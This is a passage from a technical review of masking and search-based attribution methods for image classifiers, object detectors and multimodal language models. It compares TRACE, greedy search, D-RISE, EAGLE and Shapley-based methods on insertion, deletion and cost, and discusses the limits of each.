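They also prove a new guarantee from the block assumption, but that assumption is hard to reconcile with F. If every block contains at least two regions, the picture can be divided into two parts that each include a piece of every block. By the assumption, F should be nearly as high for either part as for the complete picture. The symmetry rules this out, because the values for the two parts must add up to the value for the complete picture plus the value for the blank picture, which the proof sets to 0. The supposedly small gains from later pieces would have to add up to at least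 as much as the gains from the blocks themselves. The guarantee is therefore weak support for searches that use the two-sided objective.

### Do higher scores mean greater faithfulness?

Search has an advantage on these tests because it optimises almost exactly what they measure. If all regions count equally and the test uses the same filling, the average of F over the steps of an ordering equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, plus a constant. For the order head, body, harness, the average is (0.8 + 1.4 + 1.8)/3 = 1.33, which equals the insertion score of 0.70 minus the deletion score of 0.27, plus a constant of 0.90. RISE averages scores over random masks and does not search for the best order, so some of its deficit arises because it was designed for a different purpose.

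Optimising a measure is fine if it measures the right thing. When a search finds eight regions that score 0.8 with the rest of the image masked, anyone can confirm the result with one forward pass. The result is an observation about the model and doesn't assume that the regions' contributions add up. In this respect, search follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to answer a well-defined question by querying the model.

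However, the observation concerns a masked picture, and search tends to select masks that raise the score by chance. Suppose none of 64 candidate regions has any real effect, but the shape of each mask shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best candidate will then appear to add about 0.12. Repeating the query won't expose the error, because the same masked picture always gets the same score, so anyone checking a result found by search should score the selected regions again with a different filling. Averaging over many masks, as RISE does, reduces this kind of error.

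Greedy search does less well on μ-fidelity, which it doesn't optimise. In Gu and colleagues' comparison on CLIP ViT-L/14, it scored 0.174, above RISE and HSIC but slightly below the plain gradient's 0.188, although its insertion score was nearly twice the gradient's. μ-fidelity may be unfair to search, just as insertion favours it, because μ-fidelity adds up scores for regions and search produces an order instead. But a user who wants to predict the effect of removing arbitrary regions has little reason to prefer a greedy map to a gradient map.

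The results for misclassified pictures are harder to interpret. When ResNet-101 misclassified a picture, greedy search scored 0.548 on insertion for the true class, compared with 0.162 for RISE. At the best point along each curve, the true class had an average score of 0.776. The pictures may have contained evidence for the true class that other regions suppressed, which would be useful for a developer to know. Or it may be that a search with thousands of masked pictures to choose from can often find one that gets a high score for a class the network had rejected. The insertion score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

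Most of this evidence comes from connected research groups. Hua Zhang co-authored the papers on LIMA, PhaseWin and TRACE. The evidence would be stronger if an unconnected group compared the methods on a model trained with masks and used a different filling for the test.

#### Better insertion at the expense of deletion

On ResNet-101, starting greedy search with TRACE raised its insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened its deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. Insertion minus deletion therefore fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.706. It also fell on CLIP RN101, from 0.622 to 0.613. Starting with CoPAIR raised this difference on CLIP RN101 but not on ResNet-101.

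This is likely because TRACE scores each set only by the model's output when only that set is kept. In the sled dog example, the order head, harness, body likewise had the best insertion score (0.80) but a poor deletion score (0.40).

One defense of TRACE is that it treats insertion as the main measure for correct predictions, and that a compact set of evidence is meant to be sufficient. That is reasonable for finding a few regions that are enough to produce the prediction, but anyone looking for the regions necessary to it should give more weight to deletion.

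#### More than one set can be enough

TRACE's sets also change with the number of regions requested. On the 100 test pictures, the top four regions of the eight-region set shared only 43% of their members with the four-region set, and the top eight of the 16-region set shared 37% with the eight-region set. These overlaps are higher than the roughly 6% and 13% expected by chance, but the sets don't share a fixed group of top regions.

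The different sets worked about equally well, with insertion scores between 0.860 and 0.872 when greedy search started from TRACE sets of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 16 regions. Many pictures may contain several combinations of regions that are each enough, or TRACE may stop at different good sets because it tests so few of the possible sets. The best four regions also needn't be among the best eight, even with an exhaustive search. Running TRACE repeatedly at the same size with different random draws would show how much of the variation between sets comes from the sampling.

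The sled dog example has two sufficient sets that don't overlap. If the classifier outputs "sled dog" whenever the score is at least 0.5, the head is enough and so is the body. Covering the head wouldn't change the label, because the body and harness still score 0.7. A method that returns only the head gives a correct sufficient set, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the label depends on the head.

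This is a property of the model, and a map with one score per region does not show it either. A user can search for a second set by excluding the regions in the first, which takes up to 160 more passes with TRACE. If this search also finds a high-scoring set, the first set was sufficient but not necessary.

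## Detectors and multimodal models

The methods described so far explain one number, usually the score for a class. An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, and a multimodal language model, which accepts images along with text, returns words. Explaining either by masking requires a value function v(S) that turns the output into a number, and the resulting map explains only what that number measures.

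### Comparing detections

A detector proposes many boxes for each picture. Every proposal has a position and a probability for each class, and some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object at all. Masking part of the picture can shift all the boxes, so there is no fixed output to watch. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, dealt with this in 2021 by comparing whole detections. Their method, D-RISE, uses the same kind of random masks as RISE but weights each mask by

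similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between their class probability vectors. The objectness score comes from the proposal for the masked image, and D-RISE omits this factor for detectors that don't produce one. D-RISE compares the original detection with every proposal for the masked image and keeps the highest similarity.

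Suppose a detector draws a box labelled "sled dog", and a mask then hides the harness. One new proposal has an overlap of 0.95 with the original box but a class similarity of only 0.5, because the detector now spreads its class probabilities over different kinds of dog. Another has an overlap of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9. If both have an objectness of 0.9, multiplying the three scores gives similarities of 0.43 and 0.65, and the mask's weight is the larger of these, 0.65. This weight doesn't show whether hiding the harness affected the label or the box.

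The target can be any box and label, including an object that the detector missed. When one detector missed a backpack, the map for it still highlighted the straps. This suggests that the network had responded to relevant features and that the detection was lost at a later stage.

For most of their maps, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per picture for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. One set of masked pictures serves every detection in the image. They tested D-RISE on YOLOv3's detections in MS COCO photographs:

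| Method | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 73.0% | 0.456 | 0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 0.405 | 0.076 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 0.562 | 0.044 |

The comparison favours D-RISE because the insertion and deletion tests used its own similarity score, while the two gradient methods explained only a class probability. On YOLOv3, Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar category instead of only the one in the box.

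The D-RISE paper also tested the method on a detector trained with a planted cue, a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When the dot was moved at test time, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot.

Gu and colleagues more recently tested Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words. On MS COCO pictures cut into 50 regions, RISE-style random masking scored 0.441 on insertion and 0.040 on deletion. ODAM, a gradient method made for detectors, scored 0.310 and 0.052, and greedy search scored 0.520 and 0.038. Masking trailed greedy search by 0.08 on insertion and 0.002 on deletion, though it used 5,000 passes and greedy search used about 2,550. The gaps were larger on ResNet-101, a classifier, at 0.18 and 0.10 with the same number of regions.

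### Choosing a word to explain

A multimodal language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Attribution usually targets the probability of one chosen token. The user holds the prompt and the earlier tokens fixed and changes only the picture.

Suppose a model captions the sled dog photograph "A dog in a red harness". To explain "harness", the user supplies "A dog in a red" with each masked picture and reads the probability that "harness" comes next. If that probability is 0.9 with the complete picture and 0.3 with a blank one, the picture adds 0.6. The other 0.3 reflects the language prior, which is how likely the earlier words alone make "harness". The target can be the probability of the answer's first token for a yes-or-no question, or the sum of the token probabilities for a whole sentence.

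EAGLE, a method from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, applies greedy search to such targets. Like LIMA, it looks for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Chen and colleagues compared it with IGOS++ and with LLaVA-CAM, which adapts a smoothed relative of Grad-CAM to token probabilities. These are their results for captions from the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

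| Method | Insertion | Deletion | GPU memory | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47.2 GB | 22 s |
| IGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 96.9 GB | 63 s |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 17.7 GB | 436 s |

EAGLE needs less memory than a gradient method because it runs the model only forwards and doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass, but it takes about 7 to 20 times as long.

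LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ are both close to chance on insertion minus deletion, with scores of 0.01 and 0.05. TAM, which builds maps from activations and explains one token at a time, does better. For single words in the same model's captions, TAM took 5 seconds and scored 0.577 on insertion and 0.317 on deletion, while EAGLE scored 0.811 and 0.213. But on the older model LLaVA-1.5, TAM's insertion score was lower than its deletion score.

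EAGLE also estimates how far each token depends on the picture. It reveals the regions in the order it found and, at each step r, records the token's probability p(r). The influence score is

I = Σ_r [ p(r) − lowest p ]

A token whose probability doesn't depend on the picture scores 0. As written, the formula also gives 0 to a token whose probability jumps to its final level with the first region, because the steps don't include the blank picture. The algorithm in the paper's supplement instead subtracts each probability from the highest one. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the first formula gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.3, so comparing influence scores requires knowing which version the software uses.

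### Yes-or-no questions about objects

The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, and RePOPE corrects errors in POPE's labels. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* uses both to evaluate attribution maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The maps explain the model's decisions on POPE, while on RePOPE they are meant to find evidence that would correct its wrong answers. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

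| Method | POPE | RePOPE | Passes on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 / 0.774 | 0.375 / 0.392 | not counted |
| IGOS++ | 0.775 / 0.754 | 0.372 / 0.387 | not counted |
| PhaseWin | 0.925 / 0.416 | 0.778 / 0.142 | 2,061 |
| Greedy search | 0.931 / 0.371 | 0.806 / 0.128 | 4,092 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.935 / 0.367 | 0.805 / 0.132 | 3,878 |

LLaVA-CAM has an insertion score of 0.765 on POPE, but its deletion score is just as high, so its ranking of image regions does no better than chance. The model evidently gives its answer a high probability even with many different parts of the image missing. On RePOPE, both gradient methods score slightly below chance.

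Search found regions that strongly affect the answer, and these two gradient methods did not. The comparison leaves out TAM, so it doesn't show that every white-box method would fail. As before, search optimises what the test measures. Hua Zhang, who worked on the earlier search methods, also co-authored the EAGLE paper.

### Correcting answers with a mask

The same paper tested whether masking could correct 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RePOPE. TRACE chose 10 of about 64 regions to keep, masked the rest and asked the model the question again. The other methods in the table revealed regions in order, and a case counted as corrected if any step produced the right answer.

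| Method | Answers corrected | Attempts per case | Passes | GPU memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 188 of 270 | Every step | not counted | 27.1 GB | 11.3 s |
| IGOS++ | 196 of 270 | Every step | not counted | 35.2 GB | 22.0 s |
| TRACE | 255 of 270 | One mask | 165 | 7.2 GB | 15.8 s |
| Greedy search | 268 of 270 | Every step | 4,092 | not reported | not reported |

Memory-saving settings reduced LLaVA-CAM's use to 16.0 GB and IGOS++'s to 18.4 GB, so part of the difference in memory comes from implementation. TRACE used 4% as many passes as greedy search and corrected nearly as many answers. At TRACE's speed per pass, greedy search would take about six and a half minutes.

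The experiment follows EAGLE's procedure, in which Chen and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the error, so the search starts with the correct answer. If the model wrongly answers "yes", the search looks for regions that raise the probability of "no". TRACE then returns the best of up to 160 masks at raising that probability, which makes a high success rate less surprising.

A success, in which the model gives the right answer from the selected regions, still shows that something in the rest of the picture, or in how the regions combine, had changed its answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model failed to detect a spoon partly covered by a fork, and hiding the head of the fork was enough to correct the error. In another, a model misclassified a surfboard as a snowboard. A developer could use such cases to learn which objects a model confuses.

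Other successes may be weaker evidence, because hiding most of a picture can turn a wrong "yes" into "no" simply by leaving little to see. LLaVA-CAM's order was no better than chance, yet it corrected 70% of the answers when every step counted as an attempt, so a random order might do about as well. The comparison includes no random order or random mask to check this. The model can also respond to the mask itself. After one correction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a truck behind "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

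The method is circular as a way to correct a model's errors, because the user must already know the right answer. Suppose a model reports a snowmobile in the sled dog photograph. A search for a mask that changes the answer to "no" could succeed by hiding a shape that resembles a snowmobile, but it could also succeed by hiding a real snowmobile. To find out whether masking can detect errors, researchers would have to run the same search on correct answers. If it changed correct answers as often as wrong ones, a changed answer would not be evidence of a mistake. Chen and colleagues leave automatic detection to future work.

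### When the interface returns only text

Token targets require an interface that accepts the beginning of a reply and returns the probability of a chosen next token, or at least reports probabilities for the answer. If the interface returns only text, each yes-or-no answer scores 1 or 0. This is enough to check a finished mask with a single query. Searching for a mask is harder, because all the masks that produce "yes" get the same score, so the scores don't show which mask is closest to changing the answer.

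*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) handles open-ended replies by comparing whole texts. PixelSHAP uses separate models to find and outline the objects in a picture, which become the players in a Shapley calculation. It hides each object alone, then sampled combinations of objects, and asks the same question each time. The value v(S) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new reply and the original one, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

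The PixelSHAP test covered two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph and named the object it was about. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 60.6% of cases for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini. A baseline that chose the object nearest the centre was right 37.5% of the time.

These figures measure plausibility, because GPT-4o decided which object should matter and no test established which one did. The similarity score may also miss a negation, since an embedding may place "The dog is wearing a harness" close to "The dog is not wearing a harness", which uses nearly the same words. Rewording that keeps the meaning, on the other hand, lowers the score.

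The shape of the mask also affected the results. Goldshmidt got the 67.5% success rate by using rectangles that left neighbouring objects visible. For Gemini, the rate fell to 59.6% with masks that followed an object's outline, which left a recognisable silhouette, and to 58.1% with plain rectangles, which hid parts of neighbouring objects.

### Dividing credit between picture and prompt

All these maps hold the prompt fixed, so they can't show how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. Shapley methods can treat the text as another player. Suppose the question is "Is the dog wearing a harness?" and the probability of "yes" is 0.2 with neither picture nor question, 0.3 with the picture alone, 0.4 with the question alone and 0.9 with both. With only two players, the picture's Shapley value is

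½ · (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ · (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.3

The question gets 0.4, and the image and question together account for the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. VTRACE, a method from *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) and not a version of TRACE, applies this two-player calculation to the log-probability of the original answer. It then rescales its scores for parts of the image so that the total credit for image and text matches the split. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking within the image. VTRACE masks inputs by replacing their internal representations, so it needs more than black-box access.

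The two-way split doesn't show that most of the rise requires both inputs. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which studies classifiers that take images and text, reports the joint effect separately. On the same numbers, its formula gives 0.1 to the picture alone, 0.2 to the question alone and 0.4 to the two together. The Shapley value divides that 0.4 equally between the picture and the question. The separate figures are easier to interpret here, since the model can't use the picture to answer a question it hasn't received.

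Some methods divide the inputs more finely. *MultiSHAP* (2025) measures the interaction between every image patch and every text token, which could show whether the word "harness" interacts with the harness region. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), the players are video frames and words, and the payoff is the model's raw score for its answer to a multiple-choice question. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which studies speech recognition from sound and video, calculates a Shapley value for each input feature and each generated token, but leaves out the prompt.

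Summing such values into an image share and a text share brings back the problem of splitting regions, because cutting the picture into more patches can change the total credit for the text. A calculation with only two players, the image and the text, avoids this, but it requires removing the whole question, and a model that receives a picture without a question may start describing it. Its probability of "yes" is then a poor measure of how it uses the picture to answer.
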